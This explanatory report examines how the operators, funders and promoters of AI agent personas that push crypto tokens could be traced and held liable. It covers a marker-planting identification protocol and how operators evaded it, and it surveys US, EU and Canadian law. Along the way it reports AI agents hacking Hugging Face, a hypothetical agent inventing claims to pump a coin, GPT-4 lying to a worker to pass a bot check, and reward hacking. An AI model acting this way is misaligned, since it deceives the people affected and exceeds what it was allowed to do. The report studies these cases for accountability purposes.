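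OpenAI publicly claimed responsibility on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. It also quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Each company had half the evidence, and they put it together because OpenAI called the other company for another reason. OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, and it wanted to find out what had happened. The operator of a fraudulent persona would be unlikely to call the victims, but an independent vendor might be willing to search its logs if someone told it what to search for.

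### Planting a marker for the vendor to find

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect a pseudonymous account to a person. They note that investigators can already solve individual cases with platform records, payment trails and court orders. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and they worry that agents will produce more incidents than anyone can handle this way.

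In one protocol, an authorised body such as the police or a platform's abuse team plants a marker in something the agent is about to read. The body records when the agent reads the marker, then sends the marker and a narrow time window to the model vendors. Each vendor searches the requests it received in that window and identifies any session containing the marker and the customer account behind it. The vendor can warn or suspend that customer, or release the customer's details through legal process. The requesting body never sees other customers' conversations.

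The simplest marker is an unusual string of characters, such as an invented reference code in a support message. A persona account that answers its followers is easy to test, because the investigator can put the code in a reply and wait for a response. If an agent doesn't accept messages, the investigator has to guess which pages it will visit and plant markers there. A wrong guess produces no match, so it wastes effort but doesn't incriminate anybody.

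An exact code can be lost if a program summarises a page before passing it to the model, or transcribes the code wrongly in a phone call. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a message or the layout of a page. Each of these is common by itself, so the investigator secretly picks several from a long list, and the vendor reports a match when enough of them appear together in one session.

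The researchers tested the protocol in three settings:

- For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic chats of twelve turns each and drew the markers from a list of 30 writing habits.
- For web browsing, they planted markers in 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones.
- For hacking, they built an agent that had to break into fifteen deliberately vulnerable practice websites.

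When the operator did nothing to remove exact codes, the vendor's search recovered every code planted in the conversations and in the practice websites' responses. On web pages, some ordinary processing steps removed some of the codes, though the visible codes that the paper reports still got through more than 60% of the time. In all three settings, the search found between 96% and 97% of sessions that carried five markers of meaning and style. False matches varied much more, from 1.5% of unmarked conversations to 10.6% of unmarked web pages. Requiring all five markers to match on web pages cut false matches to 2.0% but lowered detection to 86.3%.

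Chocron and colleagues also tested operators who knew about the method and tried to defeat it, some with partial success. In the worst result for conversations, detection dropped from 96.4% to 19.2%, but the same kind of attempt had little effect on web pages. In further tests, evasion made the agents noticeably worse at their tasks. That loss of performance should deter an operator whose income depends on a lively, responsive character, although the researchers did not test persona accounts.

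The detection figures may be optimistic. The conversations were synthetic, and in the web and hacking tests the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more data. The false-match figure for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. The protocol also needs a vendor that keeps logs and searches them honestly. A match identifies a customer account rather than a person, so the investigator still needs the customer's billing details. However, one account may expose several personas if the same customer runs them all.

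The protocol's biggest gap is that it deliberately excludes agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own machines, since no vendor receives their requests. It covers open models served by a hosting company. Truth Terminal used a version of Meta's open Llama model, so whether this method could have traced it depends on whose computers ran the model. The method can in principle still trace an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who moves between vendors, but the investigator has to ask all of those vendors about the right few minutes.

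### Why a match is weak evidence by itself

A test with a 1% false-match rate can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a vendor runs such a test on 10,000 customer accounts, exactly one of which belongs to the operator, and the test always flags that account. It will also flag about 1% of the other 9,999, or about 100 innocent customers. Any one flagged account then has about a 1 in 101 chance of being the operator's.

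The general formula is d / (d + f × (N − 1)), where d is the detection rate, f is the false-match rate and N is the number of accounts searched. The figures below apply it to the results that Chocron and colleagues report, assuming one session per account.

| Test | Detection rate | False-match rate | Innocent accounts flagged in 10,000 | Chance that a flagged account is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
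| Worked example | 100% | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 | 0.6% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 | 0.1% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 | 0.3% |
| Conversations, strict setting | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 | 4% |
| Web pages, strict setting | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 | 3% |

The protocol produces a ranked list of candidates for a person to review, and the researchers do not present it as proof. Even under the strict settings, any single match is more likely to be an innocent customer than the real operator. Those settings also miss the operator more than a fifth of the time, and then everyone on the list is innocent.

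Investigators can reduce false matches by narrowing the time window, which leaves fewer accounts to search. With 200 active accounts instead of 10,000, the 1% test flags about two innocent customers. Repeating the test with fresh markers also helps. In the worked example, a second round would clear all but one of the 100 innocent accounts, and a third would probably clear that one. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a customer whose ordinary business resembles the markers could match every time. A different kind of evidence, such as a payment from the persona's wallet to the same customer, is safer.

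A long random code would appear in almost nobody else's logs by chance. On a public platform, however, other people's agents may read the reply containing the code, and their sessions would then contain it too. The vendor could check whether a matching session also produced the answer that the persona posted.

### Naming the wrong person

A correct match can still lead to someone who did nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads hidden instructions on a web page and starts stealing data for a stranger. The logs would lead to the agent's owner, who is closer to a victim than a culprit. The same problem arises with Ayrey's report that a hacker promoted coins through Truth Terminal. Before acting on an account's records, an enforcer needs to know who opened the account and who controlled it at the time of each post.

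The case of Peter Steinberger, who created the agent framework now called OpenClaw, shows how a careless investigation could accuse the wrong person. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* quotes him promising "I will never do a coin" and complaining that crypto enthusiasts were harassing him. BeInCrypto reports that when he renamed the project after a trademark complaint, scammers seized his old X and GitHub handles and used them to promote tokens that they falsely linked to him. An investigator would have found tokens named after his software and promoted from his former handles, though he had nothing to do with them. Login records from before and after the takeover should have cleared him.

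Mistakes about other parties can also remain after the responsible party has been correctly identified. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July, more than a week after OpenAI had accepted responsibility, Hugging Face was still correcting what it had attributed to third parties. The correction concerned the maintainers of ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI's agents had been taking.

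Amateurs who try to identify an operator don't have to notify the person or hear an objection first. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator but chose not to publish them because he did not think a "witch hunt" would be productive. In a thread on the forum Hacker News, one commenter mentioned an amateur investigation that might have identified the operator, and another expected death threats to follow. Nobody in the thread verified the identification, so any threats could have gone to the wrong person.

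Accusing the wrong person is harder to undo than suspending the wrong account. A platform can restore a suspended account, though the owner may have lost some income. A regulator that publicly accuses the wrong person of fraud can withdraw the accusation, but it may still appear in search results, and token holders may still blame that person. Chocron and colleagues would limit marker requests to authorised bodies, keep an auditable record of them, and have the vendor review each match before anyone acts on it. They also want the threshold for a match to depend on the consequences of an error. A weak match may justify asking a customer some questions, but freezing their money or publishing their name should require at least one independent link from the wallet, the server or the login records.

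## Legal grounds for acting against the operator

Even after identifying the operator, an enforcer has to prove that the operator broke a law or a contract. The United States has very little law specific to AI agents, so most cases would rest on older rules about fraud, negligence and misleading sales claims. These rules differ mainly in the state of mind they require of the operator, which matters a lot when software wrote the posts and the operator can plausibly deny having seen them.

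An invented case illustrates the differences. An operator gives an agent a persona account on X, a wallet holding $5,000 worth of an existing memecoin, and the instruction "grow the wallet". The operator then looks only at the balance and never reads the agent's posts. In two posts, the agent falsely claims that the coin's creators have locked their own tokens for a year and that a large exchange has agreed to list the coin. Followers buy, the price rises, and the agent sells for $80,000. The price then collapses, and the followers lose a total of $300,000. One person controls the whole set-up, and nobody has hacked it.

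### Fraud and wire fraud

A US prosecutor would probably start with wire fraud, a federal crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. The prosecutor would have to prove a scheme to get money or property by deception, a false statement that would matter to a buyer's decision, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate communications such as the internet.

The false statements and the use of the internet are easy to prove here. A promise that insiders can't sell for a year matters to almost anyone thinking of buying. Intent is harder to prove, and the alleged scheme also depends on it. The operator wanted the wallet to grow, but not necessarily through lies, and someone who doesn't know a statement exists can hardly intend to deceive people with it.

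The prosecutor's best reply is that the operator chose not to know. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court said that wilful blindness counts as knowledge only if the person believed a fact was highly likely and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An operator who never opens the feed has taken no such steps, but one who mutes replies after getting a message that the exchange listing is fake is much more likely to meet the test. Some federal appeals courts also accept reckless indifference to the truth as evidence of an intent to defraud.

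The wording of the instructions could decide the case. An instruction to "grow the wallet" is neutral, but adding "and say whatever gets people to buy" brings it close to an order to lie. An enforcer would therefore want every saved version of the character file and the prompts, and would want to know whether the operator changed them after the money started to come in.

Buyers can also sue for fraud. In California, anyone who wilfully deceives someone to get them to act to their own detriment must pay for the resulting damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *AB 316* (2025). Buyers need only show that their claim is more likely true than not, but they have the same difficulty proving what the operator knew.

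### Negligence

Negligence avoids the intent problem because it concerns carelessness. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* on a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus that set out the elements of negligence: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

The argument that the operator failed to take precautions looks strong in the "grow the wallet" case. The operator gave software a public account, some money and a goal, and set no limits on how the software could pursue it. The operator could have read its posts in a few minutes a day.

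The harm must also have been foreseeable. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so it would probably not be enough for the operator to argue that nobody could have predicted an invented exchange listing. People who build these systems have known for years that software can meet a broad goal in ways nobody wanted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives two examples. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, once trained a system to play a boat-racing game, and it scored points by circling a harbour and hitting other boats instead of finishing the race. In a later test, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out.

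The GPT-4 example is closer to this case, since the model told a stranger something false to get what its task required. But it came from a specialist test, and a hobbyist who installed an agent framework last week may never have heard of it. Buyers might do better to rely instead on the fact that, by 2026, most chatbot users know that chatbots make things up.

Duty is the weakest element because US courts are reluctant to hold people responsible for a stranger's purely financial loss, as opposed to an injury or damaged property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a huge gas leak drove residents away.

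A claim of negligent misrepresentation is a partial way around this. California also treats a false statement of fact as a form of deceit if the person who made it had no reasonable ground for believing it and meant others to rely on it. The operator plainly had no ground for believing that the creators had locked their tokens. The operator would answer that they hadn't asserted anything, so the buyers would first have to show that the agent's words count as the operator's.

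Causation is also hard to prove. Each buyer must show that they relied on a false claim and lost money because of it. Someone who bought before the posts appeared, or because the character was funny, can't show that. A memecoin's price depends on attention, so there may be many such buyers.

### Borrowing the rules for principals and agents

In law, an "agent" is traditionally a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The principal is generally responsible for what the agent does within the agent's authority. The law firm Baker McKenzie distinguishes actual authority, which the principal grants explicitly or by implication, from apparent authority, which exists when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission.

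An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), from a second law firm, Dickinson Wright, explains this rule and argues that it hurts operators, because a tool can't pursue business of its own. Courts could still apply the older rules by analogy.

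An instruction to "grow the wallet" arguably gives the software actual authority to do the usual things that make a wallet grow, such as promoting a coin it holds. It less clearly permits lying, though a principal can be liable for lies that a human agent tells in the course of authorised work. Apparent authority may be hard to establish because many followers may have thought that the character acted for itself, and those followers can't easily claim to have believed that it spoke for a human. However, a court might not be sympathetic to an operator who advertised the character as autonomous and then used that claim as a defence against the people who believed it.

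The analogy's more serious limit concerns intent. If a salesperson lies to a customer, a court can often hold the employer responsible because the salesperson meant to deceive. With an AI agent, there is no human salesperson whose intent the court could use. The court could instead treat the software as a tool and the posts as the operator's own words, but it would then have to find that an operator who never read the posts intended to deceive.

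Attribution is more useful for claims that don't depend on intent, as most contract claims don't. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract just because an "electronic agent" formed it, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. If the persona had sold coins directly to its followers and promised that the creators' tokens were locked, the buyers might have sued the operator on that promise. In the invented case, the followers bought from strangers on an exchange, so they have no contract with the operator to enforce.

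### Deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency, and section 5 of its founding statute prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's longstanding policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something that would probably affect what they do. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

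That makes section 5 the best fit for the "grow the wallet" case. Both posts make factual claims that someone could check and that would influence a buyer. Even if the operator denied that the claims were theirs, they set up the account, connected the software to it and kept the proceeds. Section 5 applies to individuals as well as companies. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official on the panel that Keith covered, said that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

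In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's usual route to federal court lets it stop a practice but not recover money for victims. To recover money, the FTC generally has to show that the operator broke a specific FTC rule, or win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The operator's ignorance therefore matters again when the FTC seeks repayment.

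Buyers can't sue under section 5 themselves, but many states have consumer protection laws that allow private claims. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who lost money seek restitution, which is the return of what the defendant received. The operator received at most $80,000, so restitution couldn't cover the followers' $300,000 loss. Those who bought from other traders would also struggle to show that the operator had received their money.

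### Breach of platform terms

The operator entered into a contract with X by opening the account, and X's automation rules make account holders responsible for what connected applications do. A claim for breach of contract requires a valid contract, a broken term and a resulting loss. If the terms prohibit deceptive posts, it doesn't matter whether the operator read the terms.

The claim belongs to X, however, which has lost very little and has no obvious reason to pay lawyers when it can suspend the account in minutes. A lawsuit would make more sense against somebody who returns after every ban, because a judge can punish that person for disobeying an order.

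A platform may also have a claim under computer access laws. Baker McKenzie describes a large online marketplace that sued the developer of an AI browsing agent for entering password-protected customer accounts and disguising its activity as human browsing. A district court ordered the developer to stop, even though customers had given the agent permission. That order is on hold during an appeal. The claim would be much weaker against the operator of a persona that posts from its own account in the way X allows.

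The operator also has a contract with the model vendor. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause makes it harder for the operator to make the vendor cover any damages. It doesn't give token buyers any rights, since they aren't party to the contract.

### How the result changes with the facts

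The table varies what the operator did and keeps the two false posts the same. The ratings are informed guesses, because no court appears to have decided a case like this.

| What the operator did | Fraud | Negligent misrepresentation | Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked only the balance | Weak, because nothing shows knowledge | Arguable | Strong for an order to stop, weaker for repayment |
| Received a complaint about the fake listing and muted replies | Much stronger, through wilful blindness | Stronger | Strong, with a better chance of repayment |
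| Read the posts, left them up and let the agent keep selling | Strong for sales after that date | Strong | Strong |
| Told the agent to say whatever gets people to buy | Strong, even without reading the posts | Strong | Strong |
| Required approval for any claim about a token, but the agent found a way around it | Very weak | Weak, if the check was a reasonable one | An order to stop is still possible |

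An enforcer can make sure the operator knows about the problem by sending links to the two posts and explaining why they are false. The operator can no longer claim ignorance about anything the agent does afterwards. This takes very little effort and works even if the evidence that the operator knew earlier is weak. The enforcer should first have the platform preserve its records, as before a suspension.

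### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. An operator clearly uses AI, so the section would cover the "grow the wallet" case.

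The section still lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that somebody else was partly at fault. The operator couldn't deny responsibility on the grounds that the agent decided to lie, but could still argue that no reasonable person would have expected the lie, that the buyers hadn't relied on it, or that the model vendor was partly to blame.

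TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill, arguing that it risked imposing strict liability, or liability without fault. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability and removed only a "theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California and that probably wouldn't have worked. The section's wording supports the committee, since a buyer still has to prove every element of negligence or deceit, including intent where the claim requires it.

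The prohibited argument is hard to separate from the permitted ones. A defendant may not argue "the agent acted by itself" but may argue "I could not have foreseen what the agent did", and both may describe the same event. The committee's analysis quotes another committee's view that the bill was an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The enacted section expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, so courts will have to decide how far it achieves that aim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems fair. The prohibition covers only civil claims, so it would not help a prosecutor.

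### The FTC chairman's position and the intent problem

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct* reports that he said he would resist descriptions of AI agents as autonomous actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". In his view, when a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, the person should answer for it.

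Ferguson was talking about AI developers whose agents had got into other organisations' computers, but the argument applies at least as well to an operator who writes an agent's instructions. It also fits his earlier views, which also put responsibility on whoever uses the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that Ferguson objected in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought it wrong to punish a toolmaker for what other people might do with its product. Under his chairmanship, the FTC later cancelled the order.

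The "grow the wallet" case doesn't fit his formula perfectly, because the operator never told the agent to lie. Ferguson says audit trails from recent incidents show systems carrying out the instructions they were given. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion differently, blaming "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The audit trail in the invented wallet case would show a short instruction followed by many choices by the model, and either side could use it as evidence. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. An operator who kept no logs would struggle to prove there had been any limits.

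Some lawyers doubt that existing law goes far enough. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Intent is hard to prove if an agent broke in without its owner's knowledge.

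Ferguson and his critics are mostly talking about different laws. Weil and Ohm are worried about offences that require intent, while Ferguson's agency enforces a statute that often doesn't. Consumer protection law covers false sales claims, so the gap in liability is smaller for a persona that makes them than for an agent that hacks. Some gap remains, because an operator who never checked what the persona was doing could be ordered to stop and perhaps to repay some money, but probably wouldn't go to prison.

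That may be the right result for someone who was merely careless. The panellists in Keith's report warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because an agent did something unlawful, and the same caution should apply to operators. They also noted that some criminal statutes require only recklessness, meaning that a person knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Such an offence could cover operators who suspect their agent is lying and carry on anyway.

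### Two federal measures that concern hacking

Two federal initiatives from 2026 sound as though they might fill the gap, but neither covers an agent that only promotes a token.

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, tells the Attorney General to prioritise three criminal laws, on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, along with any other federal crimes that apply. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), limits this instruction to anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", or who uses AI during such access to further another crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the task as prosecuting cybercrime that AI facilitates. Token scams therefore seem to be a priority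 only when they involve this kind of computer crime, even though the section lists wire fraud.

The operator in the invented case didn't break into anything, so section 4 doesn't apply. Prosecutors can still charge such an operator with wire fraud, because the order only sets priorities and doesn't change the offence. The order would apply if someone used AI to break into another person's persona account and promote a coin from it. Andy Ayrey hasn't said whether the hacker who broke into Truth Terminal used AI.

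The AI Agent Accountability Act is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. According to MeriTalk, it would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The operator would have to know they were running the agent but apparently wouldn't need to intend the hack. It is less clear whose recklessness would count, since software can't be reckless in the legal sense. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley summarizes the bill as making users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

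The bill would make developers liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack. It would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general ask courts to block operators and developers who commit or attempt hacking offences. Because the bill covers only hacking, it would not apply to false claims about a locked token supply, however reckless the operator had been.

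The bill was not law in December 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on 1 October. On 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed, and there was no sign of a vote in either chamber by early December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. The House and Senate will then have new Democratic majorities, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

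### The EU and Canada

Under the EU's AI Act, the operator is a "deployer" unless they use the AI system for a personal, non-professional activity. That exception would probably cover someone who runs a joke persona as a hobby but would be harder to claim for someone who makes $80,000 from it, though the Act doesn't say exactly where the line is. Even when the Act applies, it mainly imposes duties such as disclosing certain AI-generated content, and it doesn't give a misled buyer a claim for damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but dropped it in 2025.

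The EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, may be more useful. It prohibits people from spreading false or misleading signals about a token's price, supply or demand if they knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false. "Ought to have known" is close to a negligence standard, so the rule might apply to an operator who never read the posts. It covers only tokens that trade on a regulated platform or that someone has applied to list on one, which would exclude many memecoins.

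In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The passenger didn't have to show that anyone at Air Canada had intended to mislead him or had known what the chatbot told him.

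Token buyers could use *Moffatt* to argue that an operator is responsible for what its agent says, but the case gives them less help in showing that the operator owed them a duty of care. The tribunal based that duty on the relationship between an airline and its customer, whereas an operator may have no dealings with followers who buy a coin from strangers. The decision also comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada.

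### Prosecutions and judgments so far

As of December 2026, no individual operator appears to have been prosecuted, or to have had a judgment entered against them, over what a fundraising AI persona posted. Most of the current litigation concerns large companies. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. One, brought by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, relies on California's computer access and unfair competition laws. In the other, Florida's attorney general is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The Florida suit may eventually show how far a court will go in holding one person responsible for an AI system's behaviour, but running a company that makes models is very different from running a persona account.

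In a 2024 criminal case that is closer in one respect, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with wire fraud, alleging that he used bots to stream AI-generated songs billions of times and collected more than $10 million in royalties. They argued that Smith had designed the scheme himself and used the software to carry it out, so the operator who said only "grow the wallet" would be much harder to convict.

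## Legal grounds for acting against funders and promoters

Patrons often look like better defendants than operators. Many use their real names, so plaintiffs don't need a court order to identify them, and some could easily pay a judgment. In the "grow the wallet" case, the followers lost $300,000 but the operator took in only $80,000, so the followers' lawyers would look for others who might cover the difference. A case against a promoter with a million followers would also get attention, which might make other promoters more careful.

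Patrons are harder to pursue legally because they usually didn't write the false posts or the instruction that led to them. A case against a funder nearly always depends on showing that they helped the operator commit a wrong. Promoters speak directly to buyers, so they may also have broken a rule themselves, such as a duty to disclose that they were paid. Paid promoters are therefore the easiest patrons to pursue, though unpaid fans face little more legal risk than donors.

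### A gift with no strings attached

Suppose a funder likes the persona and sends its operator $50,000 without asking for anything in return, as Marc Andreessen did with Truth Terminal. Months later, the agent makes its two false claims about the coin. The gift was lawful, so a claimant would have to prove that the funder aided and abetted the operator, which means knowingly helping someone commit a wrong.

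The leading U.S. Supreme Court decision on aiding and abetting is *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State (ISIS) attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, because ISIS had used their services to recruit and raise money. The family relied on an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court took the meaning of "aids and abets" from general common law, so its reasoning is also useful in fraud cases, though state courts applying their own fraud law don't have to follow it.

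Under *Taamneh*, a claimant has to show that:

1. the person the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury;
2. the defendant was generally aware, when giving the help, of playing a part in something unlawful;
3. the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

To decide whether help was substantial, courts look at the kind of wrongful act, how much help the defendant gave and for how long, whether the defendant was present, and the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer and state of mind. The central question is whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong to help it succeed, and the justices didn't want lower courts to treat the factors as a checklist. A defendant who gave little help is liable only if they knew more about the wrong, while unusually direct help can itself suggest knowledge.

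The Court contrasted the platforms with Linda Hamilton, the defendant in the older case *Halberstam v. Welch*. She lived with a burglar and helped him turn stolen goods into usable money. When he killed a man during a burglary, she was liable for the death even though she wasn't there, because he relied on her help for every burglary and violence was a foreseeable risk. The platforms had treated ISIS much like any other user. The family could show that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they had some role in its activities, but not that they had knowingly and substantially assisted the nightclub attack. The family's claim that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS failed partly because the complaint didn't give the amount.

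The donor in the example is in a much better position than the platforms were. There was no fraud to know about when the donor gave the money, and the money supported the character in general rather than the two false posts. Token buyers could sue the donor under state law, and a prosecutor could charge the donor with aiding wire fraud, which requires proof that the donor intended to help the fraud. Both cases would almost certainly fail. Katherine Tomaszewski, writing for the Charity & Security Network, sees *Taamneh* as some reassurance for aid groups that work in areas where terrorist groups operate. A person who gives money to a chatbot for fun benefits from the same rule.

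The donor may be more useful as a witness than as a defendant. Someone who sent $50,000 may well have the operator's name, email address or bank details, and a subpoena for that information is much easier to justify than a claim for damages.

### An investment with a share of the proceeds

Suppose the funder pays $50,000 for 30% of the agent's revenue. If the agent sells its coins for $80,000, the funder receives $24,000. Investors usually want to know how their investment is doing, so messages or monthly reports may show what the funder knew. But aiding and abetting still requires knowledge of the fraud, and profiting from it doesn't by itself prove that knowledge.

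The buyers might do better to argue that the investor and the operator were partners. In most US states, people who run a business together as co-owners for profit form a partnership, even if they never meant to. Someone who shares the profits is presumed to be a partner, unless the share was paid as, for example, wages or loan interest. Partners are generally liable for wrongs committed in the ordinary course of the partnership's business, whether or not they knew about them, so the investor could be liable for the full $300,000 if this argument succeeded.

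The investor would reply that they had no say in running the agent, which is a good defense because courts also look for shared control. A case against someone who had bought shares in a company that owned the agent would be even harder to win, since shareholders can normally lose only what they paid. Holders of governance tokens, which carry votes on how a project is run, raise a related problem.

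A public agency can sometimes recover the $24,000 without proving that the investor did anything wrong. US courts can order a "relief defendant" to hand over the proceeds of someone else's fraud if that person has no legitimate claim to them. The investor would argue that the $50,000 investment created such a claim. It would be easier for an agency to recover proceeds that the operator gave to a friend as a gift.

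### Continued funding after a warning

A funder's liability depends on what they knew when they gave the help, so a warning can affect the legality of later payments but not earlier ones. The table shows how a US court might treat different payments in the "grow the wallet" case.

| Payment | What the funder knew | Case for aiding and abetting |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 before the false posts | Nothing was wrong yet | Very weak |
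| $2,000 a month for computing, after a complaint that AI coins are scams | Nothing specific about this agent | Weak |
| The same $2,000, after someone sends links to the two posts and proof that they are false | The agent is deceiving buyers, and the money keeps it running | Arguable |
| An extra $20,000 to spread those posts, after the same warning | The money will directly help the deception | Strong |

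The monthly payment after a specific warning is the hardest to judge. In *Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court found that communications companies had no duty to cut off customers who were misusing their services. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it also rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided trafficking by continuing to supply dealers when they allegedly knew some were breaking the law. A funder could cite both decisions to argue that continuing existing payments isn't aiding and abetting.

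However, those companies sold ordinary goods or services to a large market, whereas a patron chooses one operator and decides to keep paying. Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* notes that the Court left open cases in which someone provides a routine service in an unusual way. Paying the computing bills of one dishonest persona is arguably closer to that than running a platform open to everyone. The payment would also have to make a real difference, which is doubtful if the agent already has $80,000 of its own.

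Even a successful claim probably wouldn't help everyone who lost money. People who bought before the funder was warned would struggle to show that a payment made after the warning caused their loss. The warning is still worth sending because a funder with a reputation to protect may stop paying, whereas suspending the persona's account wouldn't cut off that money.

### Unpaid praise

Suppose a promoter with 500,000 followers calls the persona the funniest account on X and says they like its coin. The promoter owns none of the coin, and nobody has paid them. Token buyers would have to prove that the promoter made a false statement of fact, knew it was false and meant people to rely on it. "I like this coin" is an opinion, and it isn't false if the promoter sincerely holds it.

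Sharing the agent's claim that the creators have locked their tokens is riskier, but a promoter who believed the claim didn't commit fraud. Negligent misrepresentation is also a poor fit, because US courts usually limit it to people who give information in the course of business or have a financial interest in the transaction.

US promoters also have some protection under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which is best known for protecting platforms. It bars courts from treating a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. A promoter who reposts an AI persona's posts would argue that the operator provided the information, which seems reasonable but is largely untested. Section 230 doesn't cover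 anything the promoter adds in their own words, and it doesn't block federal criminal charges.

The result changes if the promoter knows the claim is false and tells followers to buy anyway. Encouragement can count as substantial assistance, and the justices in *Taamneh* gave the example of someone shouting "Kill him!" during an attack. Buyers could then sue the promoter for aiding the fraud or for the promoter's own false statements, and a prosecutor could bring charges, even if the promoter earned nothing. But the enforcer would need evidence of what the promoter knew, and a repost alone provides very little.

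### The anti-touting rule

Enforcers have a simpler case when a promoter was paid, because they can rely on the promoter's failure to disclose the payment. Under Section 17(b) of the US Securities Act of 1933, anyone who publicises a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer must disclose the payment and its amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, can enforce this without proving that the promoter lied about the investment. Prosecutors can bring charges for wilful violations, but courts have generally not let buyers sue under the section.

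The best-known crypto case involved Kim Kardashian. In 2021 the promoters of a token called EMAX paid her $250,000 to promote it to her Instagram followers. Her post carried an "#AD" label but didn't say how much she had received. In October 2022 she settled the SEC's charges without admitting or denying its findings. She agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and about $260,000 to cover her fee plus interest, and not to promote crypto securities for three years.

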